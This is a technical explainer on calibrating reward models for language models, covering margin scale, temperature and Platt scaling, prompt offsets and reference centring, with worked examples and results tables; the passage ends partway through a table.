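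*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a different penalty, which grows steeply as a predicted preference approaches certainty. If the model gives the rejected response a probability ε, the ordinary loss has a gradient proportional to ε that increases the margin, while the penalty has an opposing gradient that grows like 1/ε. The two balance at a finite margin, which again depends on the strength of the penalty.

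### Why some pairs get larger margins than others

So far the same training time has produced the same margin, but in a real network some pairs learn faster than others. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, trace part of the difference to the network's representations of the two responses. Let h(a) and h(b) be the vectors that the final linear layer receives for the chosen and rejected responses, and let D be the distance between them. The gradient for that layer has length

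(1 − σ(Δ))·D.

The first factor measures the prediction error, and the second depends only on the distance between the network's representations of the two texts. Xie and colleagues derived a similar bound for the rest of the network. They then grouped pairs with nearly the same prediction error and found that the gradient still increased with this distance within each group.

The network represents a refusal and a harmful answer very differently, so the distance D between them is large. It represents two programs that differ in one variable name almost identically, even if only one of them works. On RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often reward models score the better of two responses higher, pairs in the reasoning category had the smallest distances and the weakest updates.

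Distance affects margins more strongly than it affects gradients. A step with learning rate η changes the final layer's weights by η(1 − σ(Δ))(h(a) − h(b)), which changes the margin on that pair by η(1 − σ(Δ))D². The distance is squared because it affects both the size of the update and how much the update moves the margin. In the one-pair calculation, tD² therefore replaces t. At t = 1, a pair with D = 1 has a margin of 0.44 (a predicted preference of 61%) and a pair with D = 2 has a margin of 1.31 (79%), although each has one label and the same amount of training.

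Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, multiplies the loss on each pair by μ/D, where μ is a running average of D over recent batches. The running average is necessary because the typical distance D drifts during training. Without it, average accuracy on RewardBench fell to 67.8%, compared with 72.3% for the ordinary loss.

NormBT raised average accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points, and accuracy on reasoning by 3.3 to 7.6 points, in all four combinations of two small language models and two datasets. Each model, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, was trained for one epoch on 80,000 pairs from each dataset separately. A repeat with five random seeds and 40,000 pairs raised accuracy on reasoning by 5.2 points, with a reported uncertainty of 2.1.

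These results are about the order of responses, and Xie and colleagues do not report how NormBT affected the sizes of margins. The formula suggests that NormBT only partly removes the effect of distance on margins, because dividing by D cancels only one of the two factors. In the example above, with μ = 1, the margins would be 0.44 and 0.79. Separable data still has no finite optimum under NormBT, since a larger margin lowers a pair's loss whatever the pair's weight.

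Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace the growth of margins to the same representations. A margin is the product of the length of the final layer's weight vector, the distance D, and the cosine of the angle between that vector and h(a) − h(b). The weight vector's length starts at about 1, and it was still close to 1 after training in every model they tested. In the two models they tracked, the average distance and its spread both grew throughout training, with a lengthening tail of pairs that were very far apart. Soudry and colleagues' theorem assumes fixed representations and growing weights, so it explains why training favors larger margins better than it explains which part of a language model changes to produce them.

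To restrain this growth, Hong and colleagues added to the loss a penalty equal to λ times the square of the average reward over all chosen and rejected responses in a batch. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 80,000 pairs with three values of λ, then used RM-Bench to compare the resulting models with a published one trained on the same dataset without the penalty. The hard pairs in RM-Bench require a reward model to detect subtle differences.

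| Penalty strength λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs and lowered it on easy ones, leaving overall accuracy about the same. It also made the lengths of the representations vary less and kept them in a similar range on prompts and responses unlike those in training.

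It is less clear why the penalty narrows the spread of rewards. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the penalty pulling each reward towards zero in proportion to its size. But the derivative of a squared average is the same for every reward in the batch, and depends only on the average. A pair with rewards of 10 and −10 adds nothing to the penalty, despite its margin of 20. Over many random batches, the penalty discourages a non-zero overall average and, more weakly, differences between the average rewards of different pairs. Both are offsets, which do not affect margins. The narrower spread is therefore an experimental finding that the formula does not guarantee.

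Hong and colleagues also tested two losses that limit margins directly. A hinge loss, which stops rewarding increases in the margin beyond a set size, sometimes did better than the ordinary loss on responses from unfamiliar language models. Dividing each margin by the combined size of the pair's two rewards, √(r(x,a)² + r(x,b)²), did worse in every test. The divided margin cannot exceed √2, which limits the predicted probability of any preference to about 80%.

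### How the choice of pairs sets the target

Even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the meaning of a reward margin would depend on how developers choose the training pairs, because that choice changes the target the model learns. In best-of-N sampling, a popular method, a language model writes N responses to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and one of the others becomes the rejected response. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what a Bradley–Terry model learns from such data when the judge never makes a mistake.

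They start with a simplified version in which the rejected response is a fresh, independent draw from the language model. Let F(a) be the share of the model's responses to the prompt that are no better than a. The best-fitting reward for a response is the logarithm of how often it appears as chosen divided by how often it appears as rejected, plus an offset for the prompt. The margin between a and b is then

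N·log(F(a)/F(b)) + a term that stays bounded as N grows.

If no single response is common, the margin is close to (N − 1)·log(F(a)/F(b)). For a response at the 90th percentile of quality and another at the 60th, the margin is 0.41 for N = 2, 1.2 for N = 4 and 6.1 for N = 16, which correspond to predicted preferences of 60%, 77% and 99.8%. Only N differs between the three cases, and the judge would always prefer the first response in a direct comparison. The 77% means that, among dataset entries that pair these two responses, the better one is labelled as chosen in 77%. The worse one is sometimes labelled as chosen because it can win against a weak set of candidates before the random draw pairs it with the better one.

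The margin also depends on which language model writes the candidates. If a stronger model writes fewer candidates that fall between the two responses in quality, so that the two responses are at the 90th and 80th percentiles, their margin at N = 4 drops from 1.2 to 0.35.

In practice, the rejected response is normally either a random one of the same N candidates or the worst of them. A judge who makes no mistakes then always labels the better response as chosen, so every pair has a preference probability of 100%. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the loss then has no finite minimum, even with infinite data, unless something limits the size of the rewards. With such a limit, the learned margins approach those of the simplified version as N grows. Human annotators make enough mistakes to prevent this problem, but developers often use another reward model as the judge, as Pukdee and colleagues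 did in their experiments. A reward model that always gives the same text the same score also labels a given pair the same way every time, so its labels lack the noise that would set a scale.

Developers choose N mainly for cost and accuracy, but their choice also changes the scale of the margins. Pukdee and colleagues found that 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. A larger N therefore requires fewer labels but more generated text for the same accuracy.

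How responses are sampled affects reward margins even with ordinary comparisons if people's preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) considers unlimited data in which both responses come from the same sampling distribution. It proves that the best-fitting rewards reproduce each response's average win rate against that distribution, but not necessarily its win rate against any particular opponent. If the model does not fit the preferences exactly, some other sampling distribution over the same responses gives different margins.

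Suppose annotators are evenly split between responses a and b, 90% prefer a to c, and 60% prefer b to c, perhaps because c's error is easier to notice next to a. No set of rewards fits all three figures, since the even split requires a and b to have equal rewards and the other two figures require a to have a higher reward. If c is rare in the data, the fitted margin of a over b is close to zero, because most comparisons are between a and b. If all three responses are equally common, the margin is 0.44, which predicts that 61% prefer a to b. If almost every sampled response is c, the margin approaches 1.79, or 86%, because comparisons with c far outnumber those between a and b. Munos and colleagues avoid this dependence on how often each response is sampled by training a network that takes both responses as input and predicts the preference, without giving either response a reward of its own.

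### Comparing raw margins between models and checkpoints

If a pair's margin rises from 2.2 to 4.6 between two checkpoints of the same training run, the network may have learned something new about the two responses, or further training may have increased margins in general. The two values alone are not enough to tell which. A rule that keeps every pair with a margin above 1 will keep more pairs at a later checkpoint if all the margins have grown. Replacing a reward model with a later checkpoint can also change reinforcement learning, because larger rewards in effect weaken the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

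A better way to compare two reward models is to score the same held-out pairs with both and plot one set of margins against the other. If the points lie close to a straight line through the origin, the models differ mainly by a constant factor, and dividing each model's margins by their average size puts them on a common scale. Checking whether either set of margins gives accurate probabilities still requires fresh preference labels.

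If the points are widely scattered, no single factor will put the models on the same scale. Differences in representation distance or sampling can cause this scatter. In the three-response example, going from equal sampling to data dominated by c raises the margin of a over b from 0.44 to 1.79 but lowers the margin of b over c from 0.89 to 0.41.

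## Fitting a temperature after training

Fresh preference labels can be used both to test whether a reward model's margins give accurate probabilities and to correct their scale. The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides every margin by one positive number T without changing the network. Roitman (2026), in the practitioners' handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, credits a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues with showing that temperature scaling matched or beat more elaborate corrections on a wide range of neural classifiers.

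### The procedure

The developer holds out labelled pairs whose prompts do not occur in the training data, and divides them into a calibration set and a test set with no prompts in common. For calibration pair i, let Δᵢ be the reward of the first response minus that of the second, and let yᵢ be 1 if the annotator chose the first response and 0 otherwise. At temperature T, the predicted probability that the first response wins is σ(Δᵢ/T), and the log loss is

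L(T) = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log σ(Δᵢ/T) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(Δᵢ/T))].

The developer picks the T that minimises this loss, then reports the log loss and the ECE on the test set, because results on the calibration pairs used to fit T would be too optimistic. A T above 1 shrinks the margins and corrects overconfidence, while a T below 1 stretches them and corrects underconfidence.

Writing β for 1/T turns the problem into a logistic regression with a single coefficient. The slope of the loss is

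dL/dβ = −Σᵢ Δᵢ(yᵢ − σ(βΔᵢ)),

so at the best temperature

Σᵢ Δᵢ(yᵢ − σ(Δᵢ/T)) = 0.

There is at most one solution, because the slope rises steadily with β.

This condition can be rewritten in terms of accuracy and confidence. Let cᵢ be 1 if the reward model and the annotator agree on pair i and 0 if they disagree, and let qᵢ = σ(|Δᵢ|/T) be the model's confidence. Whichever response comes first, the term for pair i equals |Δᵢ|(cᵢ − qᵢ). The best temperature therefore makes average confidence equal accuracy when both are weighted by the size of the margin, |Δᵢ|. A pair with a margin of 4 has twice the weight of a pair with a margin of 2, and a pair with a margin near zero has almost none. Unweighted average confidence and accuracy can still differ.

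The condition has no solution in two cases. If the reward model orders every calibration pair correctly, a smaller T always fits better, which is the same problem as with separable data. If the wrongly ordered pairs have at least as much total margin as the correctly ordered ones, a larger T never fits worse, and the best available prediction is 50% for every pair.

### A success and a failure

Suppose every margin in the calibration set has size 4 and the model orders 73% of the pairs correctly. Each raw prediction is σ(4) = 98%, so the ECE is 0.25. The condition reduces to σ(4/T) = 0.73, which gives 4/T = log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1 and T ≈ 4. Dividing the margins by T changes every prediction to 73%, which reduces the ECE to zero and the log loss from 1.10 to 0.58.

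The fit needs few labels. With 1,000 calibration pairs, the measured accuracy is uncertain by about 3 percentage points (two standard errors), and T could be anywhere from 3.5 to 4.7. With 50 pairs, T could be anywhere from 2.2 to 9.5, but the fit would still reduce the average error in the predicted probability from 25 percentage points to about 5. With 200 pairs, the error would be about 2.5 points. These figures are consistent with Roitman's rule of thumb that refitting on 50 to 200 labels recovers 80–90% of the calibration gap.

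Now suppose that half the margins have size 2 and half have size 4, but the model orders 73% of the pairs correctly in both groups. The larger margins might come, for example, from pairs that the network represents as further apart, and not from clearer preferences. The condition becomes

2(0.73 − σ(2/T)) + 4(0.73 − σ(4/T)) = 0,

and its solution is T ≈ 3.3.

| Size of margin | Ordered correctly | Prediction before scaling | Prediction at T = 3.3 |
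|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 65% |
| 4 | 73% | 98% | 77% |

The ECE drops from 0.20 to 0.06 and the log loss from 0.88 to 0.59, so the temperature is well worth fitting. But the model is now underconfident on the first group and overconfident on the second. No other T would fix both, because dividing by T keeps the second group's log-odds at twice the first group's. Average confidence is 71%, two points below accuracy. The fit makes the two equal only when each comparison is weighted by its margin, so comparisons with larger margins have more influence on T.

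### What one temperature repairs

A fitted temperature corrects average over- or underconfidence and gives the margins a unit. After scaling, a margin of 1 means log-odds of 1, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Anthropic's researchers relied on this unit in 2022 when they converted their reward model's scores into Elo points, at 174 points per unit of reward. That rate holds for calibrated log-odds, so in the first example, where T is 4, a raw unit of reward would equal only about 43 points.

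The unit also helps compare checkpoints. If two checkpoints differ only in scale, dividing each one's margins by its own temperature makes their predictions identical.

Dividing rewards by a positive temperature doesn't change which response has the higher reward, so accuracy stays the same. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case. The task is to predict which of two machine-learning programs will score higher when run. The models are pairwise classifiers that read both programs together, so they are not Bradley–Terry reward models, but the temperature works in the same way. The starting model, the existing 9-billion-parameter Kev-9B, picked the better program in only 54.5% of 12,438 test pairs, with an average confidence of 89%. The trained version, ForeCritic, got 79.4% right. Lee and colleagues fitted a temperature to each model on 250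 separate pairs.

| | Kev-9B | ForeCritic |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted temperature | 12.29 | 1.086 |
| ECE before and after | 0.345 → 0.025 | 0.025 → 0.016 |
| Log loss before and after | 1.525 → 0.685 | 0.436 → 0.433 |
| Accuracy before and after | 54.5% → 54.5% | 79.4% → 79.4% |

After scaling, the two models have similar ECE, even though Kev-9B is barely better than chance. Log loss distinguishes them, with 0.693 as the baseline for always predicting 50%. Their confidence also differs. Kev-9B's scaled probabilities never exceeded 60%, while ForeCritic's unscaled probabilities exceeded 90% on 38% of pairs, and it was right on 95% of those. A low ECE means that a model's probabilities match its accuracy on average, so a model with almost no predictive ability can achieve one by keeping its probabilities near 50%.

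Dividing by a temperature also preserves the ratios between margins, which is why the second worked example failed. It doesn't remove the offset for each prompt, because offsets cancel in every margin before the division. A single temperature can't correct errors that differ by topic either. If pairs about code need a temperature of 2 and pairs about poetry need 6, a temperature fitted to both will lie in between, leaving the model underconfident about code and overconfident about poetry.

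The fitted temperature also depends on who supplied the labels. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. The reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' choices, matched those choices more often than it matched the researchers'. A temperature fitted to the crowdworkers' labels would have made the model overconfident about the researchers' preferences.

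The same caution applies to the responses. Reinforcement learning moves a language model towards responses with higher rewards, so the pairs it produces later may be quite different from those in the calibration set. Roitman lists this drift among the unsolved problems of calibrating reward models. A new temperature can be fitted to labels on the new responses, but it is impossible to tell from the original temperature alone when it no longer fits.

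### Intercepts and step functions

Platt scaling and isotonic regression can also be fitted to the same held-out labels. Platt scaling fits a slope a and an intercept b to predict σ(aΔ + b), so temperature scaling is the special case in which b = 0 and a = 1/T. Isotonic regression replaces the logistic curve with a non-decreasing function from margins to probabilities, which in practice is a step function. Both methods are more flexible than temperature scaling, but unlike temperature scaling, they depend on which response comes first in the data.

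Most preference datasets list the chosen response first, so yᵢ = 1 in every row. This does not affect the temperature fit, because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of Δᵢ and turns yᵢ into 1 − yᵢ, which leaves the loss unchanged. Platt scaling fails on these datasets because increasing the intercept b always raises the predicted probability that the first response wins, which lowers the loss when every label is 1. The fitted b therefore grows without limit, and the predicted probability approaches 100% for every pair. Isotonic regression also fails, predicting exactly 100% for every pair.

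Storing each pair in both orders fixes this, as it does when measuring the ECE. Shen, Sharma and Qin do this with their test pairs in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024). The reversed copies add no evidence, so each pair should still count only once when computing error bars.

If the data include each pair in both orders, replacing b with −b doesn't change the total loss. Since the loss has a single minimum, b must be zero there, and Platt scaling becomes temperature scaling. If each pair appears once in a random order, the fitted b is close to zero but rarely exactly zero, and the difference is noise. Keeping a nonzero b makes the predictions contradict each other. For example, with a = 1, b = 0.2 and a margin of 1 for response x over response y, the model predicts that x beats y with probability 77% and, with the order reversed, that y beats x with probability 31%, for a total of 108%.

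An intercept makes sense when the order carries information. If the dataset records which response annotators saw first, b measures their tendency to favour that position. Another meaningful order is by author. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, found that reward models give some language models' responses higher scores than people's preferences justify. Their main example is a version of Google's Gemma 2 that had itself undergone preference training. They compared the reward model's verdicts with Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous responses. The correction adds a number c to the reward of every response from the overvalued model O, chosen so that

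average of σ(r(O's response) + c − r(reference response)) = the win rate implied by the Elo scores.

Suppose the rewards for O's responses are 1.7 higher than those for the reference model's on every prompt. This margin predicts an 85% win rate, but the Elo scores imply 45%. Dividing 1.7 by any positive T leaves the prediction above 50%, while setting c to −1.9 gives 45%. One win rate can determine only one number, so the value of c depends on the scale of the rewards. If all the rewards were twice as large, c would have to be −3.6.

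Zhu and colleagues used the adjusted scores to relabel responses to 20,000 prompts and trained the reward models further on the new labels. The most biased of their five reward models improved its average RM-Bench score from 69.9% to 71.5%, compared with 70.0% after further training on the unadjusted labels. Another of the five reached 65.2% with either set of labels, so extra training accounts for some of the gains. The method also inherits any errors Chatbot Arena's voters make, since it takes their win rates as correct.

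Isotonic regression can repair the failed example with margins of 2 and 4, because it can assign 73% to both groups. However, the corrected probabilities may no longer correspond to any set of rewards. Suppose a beats b by 2 and b beats c by 2, so a beats c by 4. The corrected log-odds are about 1 for all three pairs, but Bradley–Terry margins must add, so the log-odds for a over c should be about 2. This may not matter to a developer who needs only probabilities for pairs, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for each response, so it cannot use the fitted step function directly. Isotonic regression also needs more data than fitting a temperature does, particularly among the largest margins, where a step containing only a handful of pairs, all correctly ordered, produces a prediction of 100%.

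### Measurements of reward-model calibration

Anthropic's 2022 comparison of accuracy with score differences is still useful, although the models are old. The team set aside 35% of its data for the test, instead of the usual 5%, to measure this relationship more precisely. Its helpfulness model needed almost no correction, while the model trained on mixed data was underconfident and would have benefited from a temperature slightly below 1. The team argued that good calibration let them interpret rewards during reinforcement learning, because a given rise in reward should mean a predictable rise in how often people prefer the trained model, as long as the responses stay within the range they had tested. They also found that accuracy fell when both responses in a pair had high scores. Some of that fall is compatible with perfect calibration, because two high-scoring responses tend to have similar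 scores, and a calibrated model is less accurate when the margin is small.

Later reward models have not always been so well calibrated. Shen, Sharma and Qin trained models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets and flipped some of the training labels. On UltraFeedback, which a language model labeled, the ECE was 0.183 with the original labels and 0.086 with 30% of them flipped. The models trained on flipped labels still kept 93–95% of their best accuracy on that dataset.

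Wrong labels can improve the calibration of an overconfident model. Flipping 30% of labels turns a true preference probability p into 0.3 + 0.4p, so even a unanimous preference appears in the data as 70%, or log-odds of 0.85. The network learns smaller margins, and its predictions move toward 50%. This would make a well-calibrated model underconfident. The ECE fell instead, which suggests that the original models were badly overconfident and that the noise acted as a crude temperature. A fitted temperature would have shrunk the margins without reducing accuracy. The experiment also shows that a lower ECE is weak evidence of better training data.

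Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of the Bradley–Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, a benchmark in which a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. They turned the four rewards into probabilities with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer lists by giving each response a probability proportional to e^r. They then pooled the probabilities of all four responses to every prompt, sorted them into ten bins and computed the ECE. Models with lower calibration error also tended to have higher accuracy. The association was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that answers in the last two categories are either right or wrong, so a small mistake can make an answer wrong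 without changing the model's confidence much.

Part of this association would appear even if calibration and accuracy were otherwise unrelated. If models were so overconfident that they always gave one response a probability of nearly 100%, their ECE would be half their error rate under this way of counting. A model with 70% accuracy would have an ECE of 0.15, and one with 90% accuracy would have an ECE of 0.05. Ranking such models by calibration would therefore give the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Fitting a temperature to each model first would show which of them still had miscalibrated probabilities once the scale was right.

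The formula in the paper's appendix divides each raw reward by the sum of the four rewards, with no exponentials. Raw rewards can be negative, and adding the same constant to all four would change the result, so the measurements are meaningful only if the actual calculation used exponentials.

Thies and colleagues prove that correct probabilities for every pair of responses do not guarantee correct probabilities for which response is best overall, or vice versa. This matters to anyone who fits a temperature on pairs and then uses it to choose among several responses. A developer choosing among four responses, for example, should directly measure how often the top-scoring one is really the best.

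### Separating a change of scale from a change in behaviour

A new training method may produce a reward model with smaller margins that also reacts less to superficial changes in a response, such as added headings. Merely shrinking all the rewards would produce both effects without making the model more robust. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, set up an experiment that can distinguish this shrinkage from a real improvement in robustness.

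They trained 60 reward models, one for each combination of five training losses, four kinds of label and three random seeds. Each model started from the same small language model, DeBERTa-v3-base, and trained for one epoch on the same 99,926 pairs. The losses were the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, NormBT, the penalty on average reward from Hong and colleagues (here called BSR), APLOT and DARM. APLOT subtracts an adaptive amount from each margin during training, and DARM adds the task of matching a response to its true prompt.

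Lin and colleagues used the usual hard labels and three kinds of soft label. To make the soft labels, they estimated how clear each preference was with a simple auxiliary model and mixed a tenth of that estimate into the hard label, which gave targets between 0.905 and 0.995. The "intact" version kept each pair's own target. The "uniform" version gave each pair the average target for its data source. The "reassigned" version shuffled the intact targets among the pairs within each source. All three therefore softened the labels by the same average amount, about 0.04.

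If training could set each margin separately, a target of 0.905 would give a margin of 2.3 and a target of 0.995 a margin of 5.3. The log-odds curve gets steeper towards 1, so varied targets imply a larger average margin than a uniform target with the same mean. Shuffling the targets among pairs keeps that average the same, so any difference between the intact and reassigned versions must come from which pairs received which targets.

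Lin and colleagues tested the models on 22,561 pairs with new prompts. Every soft-label model's accuracy was within one percentage point of its hard-label counterpart's, and within 0.1 points for models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. Margin sizes varied much more. The table gives each model's average margin size divided by that of the hard-label model trained with the same loss.

| Training loss | Uniform | Intact | Reassigned |
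|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| NormBT | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| BSR | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| APLOT | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| DARM | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

Intact targets kept the largest margins with all five losses, and they beat shuffled targets in all fifteen combinations of loss and seed. Three further shuffles with the Bradley–Terry loss gave similar gaps, from 0.071 to 0.081. Intact targets probably do better because the auxiliary model's estimates track difficulty. The hard-label Bradley–Terry model ordered 90% of pairs correctly in the half with the clearer estimated preferences and 57% in the other half. Intact targets therefore set large margins for pairs that the network can easily separate, whereas shuffled targets set them for random pairs. Most of the extra margin was on pairs that the hard-label model already ordered correctly, but about an eighth was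 on pairs it got wrong, so some mistakes also became more confident.

Larger margins would be valuable if they carried more information about people's choices. Lin and colleagues tested this by fitting a separate temperature to each model on 11,026 pairs and measuring the log loss on another 11,535. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the log loss was 0.514 for hard labels, 0.515 for uniform targets, 0.513 for intact targets and 0.515 for reassigned targets. The reassigned model's margins had been about 9% smaller than the intact model's, but after scaling the two losses differed by only 0.001, so nearly all of the difference in margins was a difference of scale. Intact targets had the lowest loss with all five training methods, which may reflect a small real advantage, but the confidence intervals for their lead over reassigned targets all included zero.

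In the second test, Lin and colleagues edited the responses and measured how much the reward changed. One set of edits changed length, sentiment or expressions of agreement. Another changed only the formatting, by adding a heading, a label or quotation marks at the start of lines. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the reward changed less on average with all three kinds of soft label than with hard labels, and it changed least with the reassigned targets.

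To compare the two models fairly, Lin and colleagues multiplied the hard-label model's rewards by a constant so that the model's average margin on a separate set of prompts matched that of the soft-label model. Fitting this constant requires no preference labels, unlike fitting a temperature, which matches margins to people's choices. If soft labels had only changed the scale, the rescaled hard-label model would react to edits as weakly as the soft-label model.

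That is roughly what happened for the Bradley–Terry loss. None of the three soft-label versions differed clearly from its rescaled baseline on either set of edits, and the uniform and intact versions reacted slightly more than their baselines to changes in length, sentiment and agreement. With uniform targets, however, APLOT's rewards moved about 8% less than the baseline's on the first set of edits and 13% less on the formatting edits, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The reduction on the first set ranged from 3% to 15% across the three seeds.

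Lin and colleagues ran the rescaled comparison only for the Bradley–Terry loss and APLOT, but their NormBT results also suggest more than a change of scale. With NormBT, uniform targets produced smaller margins than intact targets but larger reactions to the first set of edits. Multiplying all the rewards by one positive number would have increased both or decreased both.

A weaker reaction to an edit is an improvement only if the edit should not matter. That is reasonable to assume for an added heading, but much less so for the length edits, some of which cut a response to about 55% of its original length and may have removed half the answer. No one labelled the edited responses for quality, so the experiment can show that a model's behaviour changed on the length edits, but not whether it improved.

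## Comparing scores across prompts

Fitting a temperature does not remove the prompts' offsets, which matter when comparing single rewards, for example to keep the highest-scoring third of a dataset. Suppose the best answer to a question about the sky has a reward of 3 and the best answer to a question about drug doses has a reward of 2. The labels do not determine either prompt's offset, so they are not evidence that the first answer is better.

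The table shows three answers to each question and a filter that keeps the two highest of the six rewards. The second version adds 2 to every reward on the drug-dose question.

| Question | Answer | Original reward | Kept? | Reward with new offset | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 1 | 3.0 | Yes | 3.0 | No |
| Sky | 2 | 2.4 | Yes | 2.4 | No |
| Sky | 3 | 0.6 | No | 0.6 | No |
| Drug doses | 1 | 2.0 | No | 4.0 | Yes |
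| Drug doses | 2 | 1.2 | No | 3.2 | Yes |
| Drug doses | 3 | −0.4 | No | 1.6 | No |

Both versions rank the answers to each question in the same order and fit the training comparisons equally well, but the filter keeps entirely different answers under each version. Comparing two language models by their average reward is safer, provided both have answered the same prompts, because each offset is then included in both averages.

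### Ways to fix the offset

Offsets cause trouble even on a single prompt if a developer combines several reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) combines them to reduce the effect of any one model's errors. Suppose three models have offsets of about 0, 5 and 10 on some prompt, and otherwise disagree by only a point or two. Taking the minimum then always selects the first model's reward, and taking the median always selects the second's, so either way the other two models have no influence. Averaging avoids this because the average of the three offsets is itself an offset, but it gives no extra weight to a model that scores a response unusually low.

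Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss. For a chosen response a and a rejected response b, the loss becomes

−log σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)) + η·(r(x,a) + r(x,b))²,

where η is a small positive number. Adding c to both rewards leaves the first term unchanged and adds 2c to the sum in the second, so the best offset makes the two rewards add up to zero. Rewards of 102.1 and 100.9 would become 0.6 and −0.6. The penalty of Hong and colleagues squares the average over a whole batch, so high rewards on one prompt can balance low rewards on another. Here each pair has to balance by itself.

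With this penalty, zero represents roughly the same quality for all the reward models on a given prompt, so the minimum and median of their rewards become meaningful. But that quality is the average of the two responses in the pair, which could both be excellent or both be useless. A reward of 0.6 is therefore still little help in comparing responses to different prompts.

Reference centring has a similar effect after training. The developer samples several reference responses to the prompt from one or more language models, scores them, and subtracts their average score from the reward of every candidate. Any offset for the prompt is in both the reward and the average, so it cancels. If the reference answers about drug doses average 0 in the first version of the table, they average 2 in the second, so the best answer has a centred score of 2 in both. A centred score measures how much higher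 a response scores than what the reference models usually write for that prompt. If they all fail on a hard prompt, an answer that is only slightly less bad still gets a positive centred score.

Ratings on a fixed scale can give the offset a target of its own. Suppose annotators rate n responses to a prompt, and the network learns by minimising the squared difference between rewards and ratings. If eⱼ is the reward of response j minus its rating, and ē is the average of these errors, the loss on the prompt splits into

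(1/n)·Σⱼ(eⱼ − ē)² + ē².

The first term depends only on differences between responses, as the Bradley–Terry loss does. The second term is the squared gap between the mean reward and the mean rating. If responses rated 3 and 1 have rewards of 5 and 3, the first term is 0 and the second is 4, so training lowers both rewards. This works only to the extent that annotators apply the same standard across prompts.

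Researchers can infer ratings from real conversations without asking users for them. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model read each user's next message and judge how satisfied the user was with the response. Dropping the unclear cases left about 186,000 responses, graded from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). Their reward model, also called WildReward, predicts the probabilities that the grade exceeds 1, 2 and 3, and the reward is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 give a reward of 2.8.

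WildReward was tested on 948 held-out responses, each with positive or negative feedback. The metric was the probability that a random response with positive feedback scores higher than a random one with negative feedback, so most comparisons were between responses to different prompts. WildReward clearly beat the conventional reward models. However, its training and test labels came from the same collection of conversations and nearly the same labelling procedure. Some of its lead may therefore come from training on these users and this definition of satisfaction rather than from the loss.

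Pairwise labels can also compare responses to two different prompts. The margin is then r(x₁,a) − r(x₂,b), and the offsets of x₁ and x₂ no longer cancel. If such comparisons connect all the prompts, only one constant, shared by the whole dataset, remains undetermined.

Sun and colleagues recommend these comparisons for another reason: annotators make fewer mistakes on them. Suppose response utilities have a variance of 1 within each prompt, and the prompts' average utilities also have a variance of 1. The utility gap between two random responses then has a variance of 2 within a prompt and 4 across prompts. For an annotator with skill β = 1, comparing across prompts raises the share of correct labels from 73% to 78%. Sun and colleagues prove that it never lowers the expected share if utilities have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution of the same shape on every prompt and accuracy rises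 with the utility gap at a diminishing rate.

In the main experiments, which used 40,000 simulated labels, reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons were better at choosing the best of N responses than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The advantage was large when the same-prompt pairs consisted of the middle two of ten responses, and smaller when they consisted of the best and the worst. Because the N responses all answer the same prompt, these results show that cross-prompt labels can improve rankings within a prompt, but they do not test selection across prompts. The labels also came from another reward model, and the experiments treated its offsets as correct. Human annotators deciding whether a good poem is better than a correct proof need a standard for comparing them, and they may choose different ones.

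### Selecting responses with and without offsets

If learned offsets were arbitrary, removing them should improve selection across prompts, or at least not worsen it. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tests this on a pool of responses to many prompts, where each response has a quality label that is not used for selection. The protocol keeps a fixed fraction of the pool with the highest scores and averages their labels. It also measures, separately, how often the reward model correctly orders responses to the same prompt.

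The main pool came from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which a single annotator rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The pool contained 378 prompts with four responses each, and the selection kept 454 of the 1,512 responses, or 30%. A random selection would have an average rating of 2.83, and selecting the highest-rated responses would give 3.73. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on pairs and three on ratings. They then centred the scores on twelve reference responses per prompt, six from each of two small language models.

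| Reward model | Training labels | Average rating with raw scores | Change after centring | Selected responses replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Pairs | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% |
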